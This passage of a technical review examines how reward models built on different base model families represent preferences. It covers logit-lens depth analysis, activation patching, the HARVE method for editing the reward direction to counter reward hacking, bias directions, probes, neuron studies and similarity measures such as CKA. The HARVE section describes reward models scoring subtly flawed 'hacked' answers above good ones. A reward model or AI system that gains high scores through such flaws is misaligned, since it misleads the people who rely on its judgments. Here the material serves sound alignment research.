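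Verhoeven and colleagues were stricter about labels than most. They had one language model describe each feature and another apply the description to further examples, and they kept a description only if the second model's output correlated significantly with the feature's activity. They also caution that their associations are not causal, and that testing for causes would require intervening on the reward model's internal representations. The contrast between PRISM and Community matters for comparing families because if researchers train one dictionary on a Llama reward model and another on a Qwen reward model using different text, the feature lists could differ for reasons unrelated to either base model.

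## The scoring direction and the layers where preference forms

The directions a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its training text, but a scalar reward model already contains one direction that certainly matters, the reward direction w_r. Anyone with the weights can measure hidden states along w_r at every layer to find where the preferred response starts to score higher than the other. They can also edit w_r and see which preferences change.

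### Following a preference through the layers

For ordinary language models, a method from 2020 called the logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Nadaf does the same for reward models, using w_r in place of the unembedding. For a preference pair, the gap after layer ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = w_r·( h⁺(ℓ) − h⁻(ℓ) ),

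where h⁺(ℓ) and h⁻(ℓ) are the residual streams at the last token of the preferred and the rejected response. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the change in the gap from one layer to the next is exactly what that layer contributed:

Δ(ℓ) − Δ(ℓ−1) = w_r·(output of layer ℓ for the preferred response − output for the rejected one).

Nadaf defines the crystallisation depth as the depth at which the gap first reaches half its final size. For example, if the gap in a 32-layer model is 1.0 after layer 20, 2.6 after layer 28, 3.4 after layer 29 and 6.4 at the end, it first reaches the halfway value of 3.2 after layer 29, at a depth of 29/32, or about 0.91. Nadaf measured this depth on pairs from RewardBench in two reward models, Skywork's v0.2 model (built on Llama 3.1 8B) and ArmoRM (built on Llama 3 8B).

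| Pairs about | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

Both models are 32-layer Llamas, so the base model family can't explain the difference between them. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's output layer, which has 19 objectives. Differences in training could also contribute.

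Part of the difference may come from the measurement. The average of ArmoRM's 19 directions stands in for w_r here, but ArmoRM never outputs the score along that average. Its real score depends on weights that vary with the prompt and on a further correction. The final gaps along the average direction are also tiny, so a small fluctuation in an early layer can reach half of the final gap. The ArmoRM results fit this explanation, because across all four rows, the smaller the final gap, the earlier the crossing. Correctness has the smallest gap and also the largest spread between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Four rows are not many, but Skywork's depths show no such pattern.

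Skywork's figure of 0.90 is more stable, but it is safer to read it as the depth at which the preference lines up with w_r, which may be well after the preference forms. Training fits w_r to the hidden state at the last layer. An earlier layer could represent the same preference along a different direction, which later layers then turn towards w_r, and the lens would not detect it. The tuned lens, a refinement for language models, learns a correction for each layer to deal with this, but Nadaf's lens has none. Zhang and colleagues' truncated reward models give another reason for this reading, since they suggest that half of Llama 3.2 3B's layers can be enough to judge responses fairly well. However, those layers were trained for the purpose, so the result doesn't show what happens halfway through Skywork's model.

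Nadaf also compared the shapes of the two models' curves on one pair per dimension and found correlations between 0.81 and 0.85. Two curves that both start near zero and rise towards the end would correlate strongly anyway.

Comparing families is feasible. Nadaf's library already supports Gemma 2 and Mistral, and it measures depth as a fraction of a model's layers, so models with different numbers of layers can be compared. Nadaf proposes running the library on Skywork's Gemma models but has not yet done so. Skywork's v0.2 pair, a Gemma and a Llama trained on the same preference data, would be the obvious place to start.

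### Why layer contributions and patching disagree

When Nadaf splits the score by layer, the last layers contribute the most. In both models, the MLP in the last layer is among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. Activation patching gives a very different ranking. For the first pair in each of these dimensions, Nadaf runs the preferred response through the model 64 times, each time replacing one attention or MLP output with the corresponding output from the rejected response, and records how much the score changes.

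In Skywork's model, the rank correlations between contribution and patching effect were −0.45 for the helpfulness pair, −0.26 for correctness and −0.07 for safety, an average of −0.26. ArmoRM's were −0.28, +0.13 and +0.08, an average of −0.03. On the helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs in Skywork's model contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the MLPs in the first two layers had the largest effects, 30.31 and 11.53.

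Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate when one late component changes. This cannot be right for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and w_r come after it. Replacing its output at the last token must change the score by roughly the difference in its contribution.

A better explanation for the near-zero effects of the late MLPs is that the patch probably never reached the token that determines the score. The library copies activations only at positions that both responses have, and the responses usually differ in length. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activations. The last MLP works on each token separately, so patching it at earlier positions cannot affect the score. Contributions, by contrast, are measured only at the last token.

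The very large effects in the first layers have a different cause. An early MLP's output depends mostly on the token at that position, so copying it from the rejected response comes close to swapping the text, but the rest of the residual stream still carries the original tokens. A complete swap would change the score by the gap between the two responses, which averages 6.4 for helpfulness pairs. An effect of 30 suggests that the model was scoring a garbled mixture of the two.

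Patching only the last token, or using responses of equal length, would be a fairer test of whether a layer's contribution to the score predicts its causal effect. The large contributions at the end of the network are consistent with a preference that forms much earlier but appears along the scoring direction w_r only in the last few layers.

### Editing the reward direction

Reward hacking means earning a high score through features other than quality. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) try to reduce it by changing only w_r in a reward model. They built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one containing a specific flaw, such as an invented court case or a missing element of a legal test. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For those, two attorneys prepared the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote them to include the flaw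 while keeping the length almost the same.

HARVE starts with the three or four professional categories in which a reward model does worst on the training pairs. For each category k, it takes only the pairs that fool the reward model and averages the difference between their final hidden states:

v_k = average of (h_hacked − h_good), scaled to length 1.

These directions can overlap, so the method finds a set of perpendicular directions that span the same space and puts them in the columns of a matrix U. The part of w_r that lies in this space is UUᵀw_r, and the edited reward direction is

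w_new = w_r − α·UUᵀw_r.

With a single direction v and w_r·v = 0.4, setting α to 1 reduces the weight on v to zero, 1.25 makes it −0.1, and 2.5 makes it −0.6. The researchers chose α separately for each reward model, and it was above 1 every time, so in practice HARVE makes each reward model penalise the directions it used to reward.

The table shows percent accuracy before and after the edit. The last column covers the Hard items of RM-Bench, the test that Sun and colleagues used to study format bias.

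| Reward model | Base model | α | Targeted categories | Other categories | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | Qwen3 | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2-reward, 1.8B | InternLM2 | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM, 3B | Llama 3.2 | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | Llama 3.2 | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
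| RM-Mistral, 7B | Mistral | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX, 8B | Llama 3 | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork v0.2, 8B | Llama 3.1 | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2-reward, 20B | InternLM2 | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

Accuracy on the targeted categories rose by 24 points on average. (Liu and colleagues give 21.1 in their summary, which doesn't match their results for the individual models. They also write that accuracy on the other categories improved in all eight models, but it fell slightly in three.) Brief fine-tuning on the same hacked pairs, with w_r frozen, raised accuracy on the targeted categories by only about 7 points, though this comparison somewhat favors HARVE because the fine-tuning used fewer than a thousand pairs. The gains on RM-Bench are also not fully independent evidence,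 because the researchers considered RM-Bench results when choosing α.

The size of the gains shows no sign of depending on model family. The four Llama models gained between 17 and 36 points, and the other four gained between 15 and 32. Starting accuracy predicts the gains much better. The three models that started below 58 percent gained 29 points or more, while the two that started above 73 percent gained 15 and 17.

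The eight models also have similar weaknesses. For all of them, the worst categories included answers that leave out an element of a legal test and answers that drop hedges such as "likely". This suggests that reward models commonly prefer unhedged answers, whichever family they come from.

HARVE also helps to separate what a reward model represents from what it rewards. Editing w_r leaves every hidden state unchanged, so the hidden states of these models, from four families, must already have contained the information needed to tell most of these good answers from the hacked ones. The original w_r weighted that information wrongly. Puri and Prakash's further training reversed preferences while w_r barely changed, so a reward model's preferences can evidently change through either w_r or the hidden states.

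The study's argument that fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards is weaker than it looks. The cosine between w_r and a hacking direction averages 0.24 when the direction is computed from fooled pairs only, and −0.05 when it is computed from all pairs. But a pair counts as fooled only if w_r·(h_hacked − h_good) is positive, so the average over fooled pairs has to be positive too. Some of the directions also come from as few as three pairs.

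HARVE has to find its directions afresh for every reward model. The hidden states range from 1,024 numbers in the Qwen3 model to 6,144 in the larger InternLM2 model, so most of the directions don't have the same number of entries. The Mistral model and the two 8B Llama models all have a width of 4,096, but equal width doesn't make the coordinates mean the same thing in different families. Some transfer between the two 8B Llama models seems possible, because Sun and colleagues reused one Llama reward model's format features in others, but the HARVE study doesn't test this.

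The same property can also affect each model's scoring differently. The researchers computed a style direction from the difference between long and short good answers. Removing it from w_r raised accuracy on the targeted categories by 8.6 points in the GRM model and lowered it by 15.4 points in the smaller InternLM2 model. Accuracy barely changed in the larger InternLM2 model, so this variation doesn't correspond to model family either.

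### Llama and Qwen reward models from one recipe

HARVE's eight reward models come from different developers and differ in both base model and training data. Fein and colleagues' five models allow a closer comparison, because two are the 8B Llama and Qwen versions of *Skywork-Reward-V2*. A third, from Malik and colleagues, also started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but was trained on different data. If a difference comes from the base model, the two Llama models should resemble each other and differ from the Qwen model.

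For each bias, the researchers found a direction from contrasting answers and removed it from the hidden states, as they did for hedging. Because the score is linear, removing a direction from the final hidden state gives the same score as removing it from w_r, so this method is close to HARVE with α = 1.

They tested length on school mathematics problems with three answers each: a short correct one, a wrong one of similar length, and a correct one nearly three times as long. To test confidence, they added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer, noted which version scored best, and correlated this with whether the reward model had picked the right answer. For sycophancy, they used questions that the reward model could answer correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer.

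| Measure | Skywork, Llama 8B | Malik and colleagues, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer beats wrong answer | 75.2% | 81.2% | 84.9% |
| Long correct answer beats wrong answer | 67.7% | 56.2% | 71.0% |
| The same, length direction removed | 69.8% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | 27.1 points | 22.6 points | 23.1 points |
| The same, hedging direction removed | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |
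| Correlation of confidence with correctness | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| The same, confidence directions half removed | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The same, confidence directions fully removed | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Sides with the user's wrong answer | 30.8% | 58.3% | 23.7% |

Most rows in the table do not split by model family. Removing the length direction recovered 19 points in one Llama model and 2 in the other, with Qwen in between. The two Llama models also differ far more from each other in sycophancy than Skywork's Llama and Qwen models do. The pattern is similar when a classifier tries to read an answer's position in a list of options from the hidden state. It scored 0.64 on Skywork's Llama model, 0.89 on the other Llama model and 0.94 on Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different training on the same base can therefore produce larger differences than a change of family.

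Confidence is the exception, since fully removing its directions more than halved the correlation in both Llama models but doubled it in the Qwen model. The correlation also improved in Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 0.07 to 0.15. The two Llama models had different training data, so the base model is a natural explanation for the difference. Fein and colleagues suggest that in a well-calibrated reward model, the representation of stated confidence overlaps with the model's estimate of whether the answer is right, so removing one damages the other. In a poorly calibrated model, they suggest, the same directions mostly encode a general preference for high confidence.

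This is the clearest sign in these experiments of an internal difference between families, but the evidence is limited to two models per family. The Llama models were also better calibrated at the start, which may explain the difference. Removing half of the confidence directions brought all three 8B models to nearly the same correlation, between 0.33 and 0.35. The Llama and Qwen models may therefore differ in degree, with the best amount to remove depending on the strength of the original bias.

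These edits have little effect on general accuracy. On *RewardBench 2*, removing any one of the bias directions changed the scores of the two 8B Skywork models by less than a point.

### The text behind a direction

A direction found by contrasting answers captures every consistent difference between them, including differences the researchers did not intend. In Fein and colleagues' length test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote all three answers to every problem. Each Skywork model's length direction therefore came from Llama text, although only one of the two models belongs to the Llama family.

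This would not matter if reward models were indifferent to who wrote a response, but they are not. Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 responses and measured how typical each was of ten language models. For a language model m, they took the log probability per byte that m gave to the response, and subtracted the median of the other nine models' values:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other models.

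The subtraction removes what all the models find likely, and leaves what is particular to m. They then correlated Δs_m with the rewards.

| Text typical of | Skywork, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −0.21 | −0.12 |

The two reward models have very similar preferences. Neither noticeably favors its own base model, and the Qwen reward model's correlation for Qwen3 8B is slightly lower than the Llama reward model's. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text from their own base model or its close relatives, but their training sets were much smaller. After training on the same 26 million preference pairs, the two models' preferences for particular writers seem to come mostly from the data.

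HARVE could have the same problem. GPT-5-mini wrote every hacked answer in the categories it uses, so a hacking direction may partly capture the style of GPT-5-mini's rewrites. Penalising that style would raise accuracy on the test pairs, which come from the same process, without making the reward model better at spotting flaws. Results on other data are some evidence against this. Accuracy on answers to the wrong question, which come from an older benchmark, rose by 18 points in the Mistral model and 17 in the Qwen3 model. In the other six models the change was between −3 and +9 points, so some of what HARVE learns transfers, but the amount varies widely between models.

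Nadaf's concept directions show that such results can be hard to interpret. In Skywork's model, the direction for confidence has a cosine of 0.26 with w_r, and the direction for hedging has a cosine of 0.25. The two concepts are nearly opposites, so one would expect their cosines to have opposite signs. The confident and hedging answers probably share some other property, such as being more elaborate than the plain versions. Agreement with the user had the highest cosine of the six concepts, at 0.34. Yet when Nadaf used the model to score two pairs of answers directly, it scored an honest correction far above flattering agreement.

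Nadaf also added varying amounts of each concept direction to the residual stream and found that Skywork's score rose linearly with the amount added. Each slope is about 2.9 times the direction's cosine with w_r, as the formula r = w_r·h + b predicts for a vector added near the end of the network. The linear increase is therefore not separate evidence that the directions represent the concepts.

Researchers comparing a concept in a Llama and a Qwen reward model should at least use the same contrasting texts for both, and repeat the comparison with texts from several writers. Fein and colleagues found it worthwhile to rebuild their length direction for open-ended questions instead of reusing the one from mathematics problems.

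### What probes find in different base models

Linear probes do not use w_r. Huo and colleagues ran theirs on five base models as well as on finished reward models, so their benchmark, MRMBench, is one of the few places to look for family differences in what information is available before reward training. The table compares some of the reward models with the closest base model they tested. It gives accuracy on harmlessness and the average over all six qualities, on the easier version of the benchmark.

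| Closest base model tested | Harmlessness | Average | Reward model | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.4 | 75.2 | QRM v2 | 86.5 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 71.8 | FsfairX | 83.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 78.1 | 73.5 | UltraRM-13B | 54.5 | 74.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 68.6 | 68.5 | RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68.7 | 69.2 | RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 74.4 |

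The averages are too unreliable to establish that Llama models start ahead or that reward training helps everywhere, although they seem to show both. UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B have the same average, and their six individual scores are the same to within 0.1 point, though published in a different order. A 13B Llama and a 2B Gemma are unlikely to match this closely by chance. Most likely, both probes learned nothing and always predicted the most common label.

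If so, a probe with no information would score 74.4, and four of the five base models score below that. Several other reward models score between 90.7 and 91.1 on complexity, where always predicting the most common label would give 90.9. The probes trained for only about 100 steps at a low learning rate, so a low score may also mean the probe had not finished learning.

Harmlessness is more informative, because always giving the most common label would yield only 54.5 percent. All three Llama base models score between 77 and 80 percent, while Mistral and Gemma score about 69 percent. Harmlessness therefore seems easier to read from the final hidden states of the Llama base models than from those of the other two. The reward models built on Llama 3 and 3.1 keep that lead, and RM-Mistral-7B still scores close to its base model.

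The difference could come from instruction tuning rather than the model family. The Llama models are all instruction-tuned assistants, while the Gemma model is only pretrained, and developers give their assistants different amounts of safety training. The models also differ in size. The comparison includes no Qwen base model, and the one Qwen-based reward model, built on Qwen2 7B, scored 73.5 on harmlessness.

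### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

Directions and probes mostly describe the final hidden state. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) looks at individual neurons, the entries in the inner layer of each MLP. It is one of the few studies to train reward models from two families under identical conditions and then examine their internals. Tanwar and Atanasova used three sizes of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, and three sizes of SmolLM2, a recent family of small models from Hugging Face. The largest base has 1.7 billion parameters. They fully fine-tuned separate reward models from each base on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons and both, with three random seeds for each, producing 54 reward models.

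Training for helpfulness and harmlessness together often gave worse results than training for one alone. To find out why, the researchers ranked neurons by their average activation on the relevant data and kept the top 10 percent. About half of the neurons selected in the helpfulness model were also selected in the harmlessness model. Choosing the same number of neurons per layer at random gave a 30 percent overlap, which is high because the selected neurons cluster in the later layers.

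Setting the shared neurons to zero in the model trained on both goals lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to neurons that belonged to only one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-goal model into the combined one. They scored a task +1 if both substitutions moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average score was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with +0.09. This is fairly good evidence that the two goals compete for the same neurons on harmlessness tasks, but weak evidence that they do on helpfulness tasks.

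Tanwar and Atanasova report the overlap only as an average across both families, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-2 and SmolLM2 share neurons between goals to the same degree. They do report some other results for each base model. Setting the selected neurons to zero in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 14.6 to 24.5 points in the three SmolLM2 sizes. In GPT-2, it lowered accuracy by 17.3 points in the medium size and 1.5 in the small one, and barely changed it in the large one. GPT-2 therefore seems less dependent on these neurons on average, although the drop in its medium size is within SmolLM2's range.

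The two families differ more clearly in how their neurons respond to preferred and rejected answers. The typical difference in activation between the two kinds of answer is larger in every SmolLM2 model than in any GPT-2 model with the same training goal, often by a factor of about two. However, the families use different MLP designs, so their raw activations are not directly comparable. Dividing each difference by the typical activation in the same model would allow a fair comparison.

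The comparison with random neurons also doesn't account for the most obvious source of overlap, which is that the helpfulness and harmlessness models start from identical weights. A neuron that was already highly active in GPT-2 will probably rank near the top in both, regardless of the preference data. Ranking the neurons of the original GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models on the same texts would show how much of the 50 percent overlap existed before reward training.

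## Measuring similarity between models with different internal coordinates

Two reward models built on the same base model start from identical weights, so a direction in the hidden state usually keeps roughly the same meaning in both. This is why Sun and colleagues could take the format features found in one Llama reward model and remove them from five others. A Llama and a Gemma reward model have no common starting weights, so the tenth number in one model's hidden state does not correspond to the tenth number in the other's. Researchers have to compare such models through something both share, usually a set of inputs.

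### Why the coordinates differ

Suppose that one reward model's hidden state for a response is h = (3, 1) and its reward direction is w_r = (0.5, −0.3). Ignoring the constant term, the score is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. A second model has the same two features in the opposite order and represents one of them twice as strongly, so its hidden state is (1, 6). With w_r = (−0.3, 0.25), its score is also 1.2. More generally, for any invertible matrix V, the hidden state Vh and the reward direction (V⁻¹)ᵀw_r give the same score as h and w_r. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that more training data cannot determine which of these equivalent versions a model with a linear output layer learns.

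They tested this on linear autoencoders, which are very simple networks that compress and then reconstruct an input. Without a penalty on the weights, none of 48 pairs of training runs came within 0.01 of perfect similarity on CKA (defined below) at any finite sample size. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples. Several of the theory's predictions failed in small image classifiers, so the result is a warning that random initialisation can affect measured similarity, but not an estimate of how much it does so in large reward models.

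Models with different widths also pose a problem, because no invertible matrix maps between spaces of different dimensions. Measures based on shared inputs avoid both problems because they compare only how each model arranges those inputs relative to one another. But they give one number for the whole arrangement and don't identify the features behind a difference.

### Tokenizers, depths and score scales

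A Llama and a Gemma reward model split the same response into different tokens, so the fifth activation in one may cover different text from the fifth in the other. Researchers usually compare only shared tokens, but this leaves out much of each vocabulary. The 85,517 shared tokens that Christian and colleagues ranked are about two thirds of Llama's vocabulary and one third of Gemma's, and words that are single tokens in both tend to be common. For whole responses, researchers can use the last token's activation alone or average over all tokens, though averaging hides where in the response two models differ.

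Giving each model its own chat template keeps the input in the format it was trained on, but the text around the response then differs between models. A common plain format makes the text identical but may be unlike anything in their training data. Running the comparison both ways would at least show whether the choice of format affects the measured similarity.

When models have different numbers of layers, researchers usually match layers by relative depth, pairing layer 16 of a 32-layer model with layer 21 of a 42-layer one. This assumes that both networks perform the same functions at the same fraction of their depth, but Nadaf found very different depth profiles even in two 32-layer Llama reward models. The alternative is to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 32 and 42 layers, this produces 1,344 pairs, so the highest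 similarity will be high partly by chance.

Reward models' scores have no common scale, so researchers convert them to ranks or standardise them. Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. In the crowded middle of a 128,000-token vocabulary, a small change in score can move a token past thousands of others, while a large change at the top may move it by one place. Standardising, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, keeps the relative gaps. But the results depend on which inputs are in the set, and a few extreme scores can make the other differences look small.

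### Three measures of similarity

Let X be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each coordinate, and let Y be the corresponding table for the other model. We subtract each column's mean so that every column is centred on zero.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists of distances:

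RSA = corr( ‖x_i − x_j‖², ‖y_i − y_j‖² ), over all pairs i < j.

Some versions use a different distance measure or correlate ranks. The analysis in which the base model accounted for 27 percent of the variance applied the same idea with reward models in place of inputs.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible:

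ρ₁ = max over a and b of corr( Xa, Yb ).

It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of dimensions. The average of all the correlations is a common summary.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares every column of one model with every column of the other:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

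### Nearly identical models with unrelated rewards

In this example, two reward models each have two coordinates and score four responses, two to a question about cooking and two to a question about programming.

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, first | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Cooking, second | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| Programming, first | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| Programming, second | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

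The first coordinate is (10, 10, −10, −10) in both models and separates the topics. The second is (1, −1, 1, −1) in A and (1, −1, −1, 1) in B. All the columns already average zero. Within each model the two columns are perpendicular, so XᵀX and YᵀY both have 400 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each has a norm of √(400² + 4²) = √160,016. The only nonzero entry in YᵀX is the 400 from the two topic columns. Therefore

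CKA = 160,000 / 160,016 ≈ 0.9999.

If both models use the second coordinate as the score, A's scores are 1, −1, 1, −1 and B's are 1, −1, −1, 1, so their correlation is zero. The models agree about the cooking responses and have opposite preferences about the programming ones, even though their representations are almost identical by CKA.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Value here |
|---|---|---|
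| RSA on squared distances | shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling | 0.9998 |
| RSA on ranked distances | the same, and any distortion that keeps the distances in order | 0.50 |
| CCA, average correlation | shifts and any invertible linear change | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling | 0.9999 |

CKA misses the difference because it gives much more weight to directions with more variance. The topic coordinate enters the formula as 400² and the scoring coordinate as 4². CCA weights every direction equally and gives one correlation of 1 and one of 0. It also ignores exactly those changes that a new linear output layer could undo, which seems ideal for reward models, but it needs many inputs. If both models have 4,096 coordinates and there are no more than 4,097 inputs, CCA will generally give perfect correlations even between unrelated models.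 SVCCA, a common variant, deals with this by first dropping the directions with the least variance. Here, keeping 99 percent of the variance would leave only the topic, and the similarity would be 1.

The example resembles real preference data, where the two responses in a pair usually share a topic and much of their content. Reward training uses only what differs between the responses, and a comparison of reward models could do the same by using the differences h⁺ − h⁻ instead of the hidden states themselves. In the example, these differences are (0, 2) and (0, 2) for A and (0, 2) and (0, −2) for B, and CKA without centring gives 0.

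### High similarity in trained models

Results from language models confirm that behaviour can change a great deal while CKA hardly changes. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied mid-training, an extra round of training on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and other text before reinforcement learning (RL). It ran the same 200 prompts through three models at each stage and compared the hidden states, averaged over tokens, layer by layer. The table gives the percentage of 200 mathematics problems solved at each stage and the lowest CKA in any layer between the mid-trained and post-RL models, measured on mathematics prompts.

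| Model | Solved: base | After mid-training | After RL | Lowest CKA, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 16.9 | 75.5 | 79.5 | 0.9997 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 43.1 | 64.6 | 0.9996 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 66.6 | 61.6 | 83.0 | 0.9993 |

CKA also stayed above 0.998 on Wikipedia and web text, though it can fall much lower. Between the base and mid-trained versions of Nemotron-H, it dropped to about 0.41 in one layer, although the share of problems solved changed by only 5 points. RL then raised that share by 21 points with almost no change in CKA. In this model, a larger change in CKA did not mean a larger change in behaviour.

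These are language models, not reward models, and Runwal and colleagues measured their hidden states while they read short prompts. Solving a problem took well over a thousand tokens, so small changes at each step could add up. The results therefore don't show that RL acted on a low-variance direction like the one in the example with four responses.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8B reward models on preference labels produced by much smaller models, and found that the trained reward models often transferred poorly to other preference datasets. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes the squared distance between the reward model's hidden states and those of its frozen base model, which is possible only because the two models share coordinates.

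They then used CKA and CCA to measure how far the representations of Llama reward models had moved from those of the base model. ANCHOR generally reduced this movement, which was mostly in the middle and final layers. With the strongest penalty, which kept the reward model closest to the base, accuracy was 76.6 percent on held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, the training dataset, and 58.2 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A penalty one hundredth as strong allowed more movement and raised accuracy to 77.6 and 61.2 percent.

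Similarity to the base model doesn't show whether a reward model has kept useful information about preferences, so Le and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the frozen hidden states, using HelpSteer3's original labels, and tested it on three datasets. The probe's accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 75.2 percent with ANCHOR and 71.1 percent with ordinary training. On Anthropic's data, it was 60.0 and 55.1 percent. They don't report results for the same probe on the untouched base model, so the higher accuracy could come from information that ANCHOR preserved or from information that training added. They also trained Qwen reward models, with three seeds for each setting, but measured CKA and CCA only between the Llama reward models and Llama's own base.

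### Similarity that arises by chance

CKA can also be high for two models that have nothing in common. To find the level expected by chance, one can shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations for one text meet the other model's activations for a different text. Shi, Han and colleagues give the average CKA after shuffling as

√(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1), with P = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ are the variances along a model's principal directions. P is an effective number of dimensions. It equals 100 if the variance spreads evenly over 100 directions and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. In the example, P is 1.02 and n − 1 is 3, so shuffled inputs would give an average of 0.34. If two models' activations were independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, 200 inputs would give a CKA of about 0.95. Real activations vary along far fewer effective directions, but the chance level still differs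 between models, and a wider or more varied model can look more similar to everything.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates the problem by comparing a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with unrelated random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. By the formula above, the expected CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. The usual remedy is debiased CKA, which replaces each term with an estimate that averages zero for unrelated data and can therefore be negative. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to the representations or shuffling the inputs raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

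*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular debiased estimator can give arbitrarily low similarity scores to perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample both the inputs and the neurons. This mainly affects brain recordings, since anyone with a model's weights can record every coordinate.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the inputs many times, recompute the score each time, and take the level τ that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

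s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

A raw similarity of 0.6 with τ at 0.5 becomes 0.2. If a study reports the best match among many pairs of layers, the shuffled runs must also search for the best match. Otherwise, deeper models get more chances at a high score.

### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if their architectures, data and training objectives differ. If this is right, the choice between Llama and Qwen as the base model should affect a reward model's representations less as both families become more capable.

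The main evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. For each image and its caption, the test finds the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many the two models share. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. The overlap was modest in absolute terms. For one pair of models re-examined in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), it was 13.5 percent, compared with about 1 percent by chance.

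Papers disagree about how strong this evidence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation and calls for tests of how a model uses its representations in a task.

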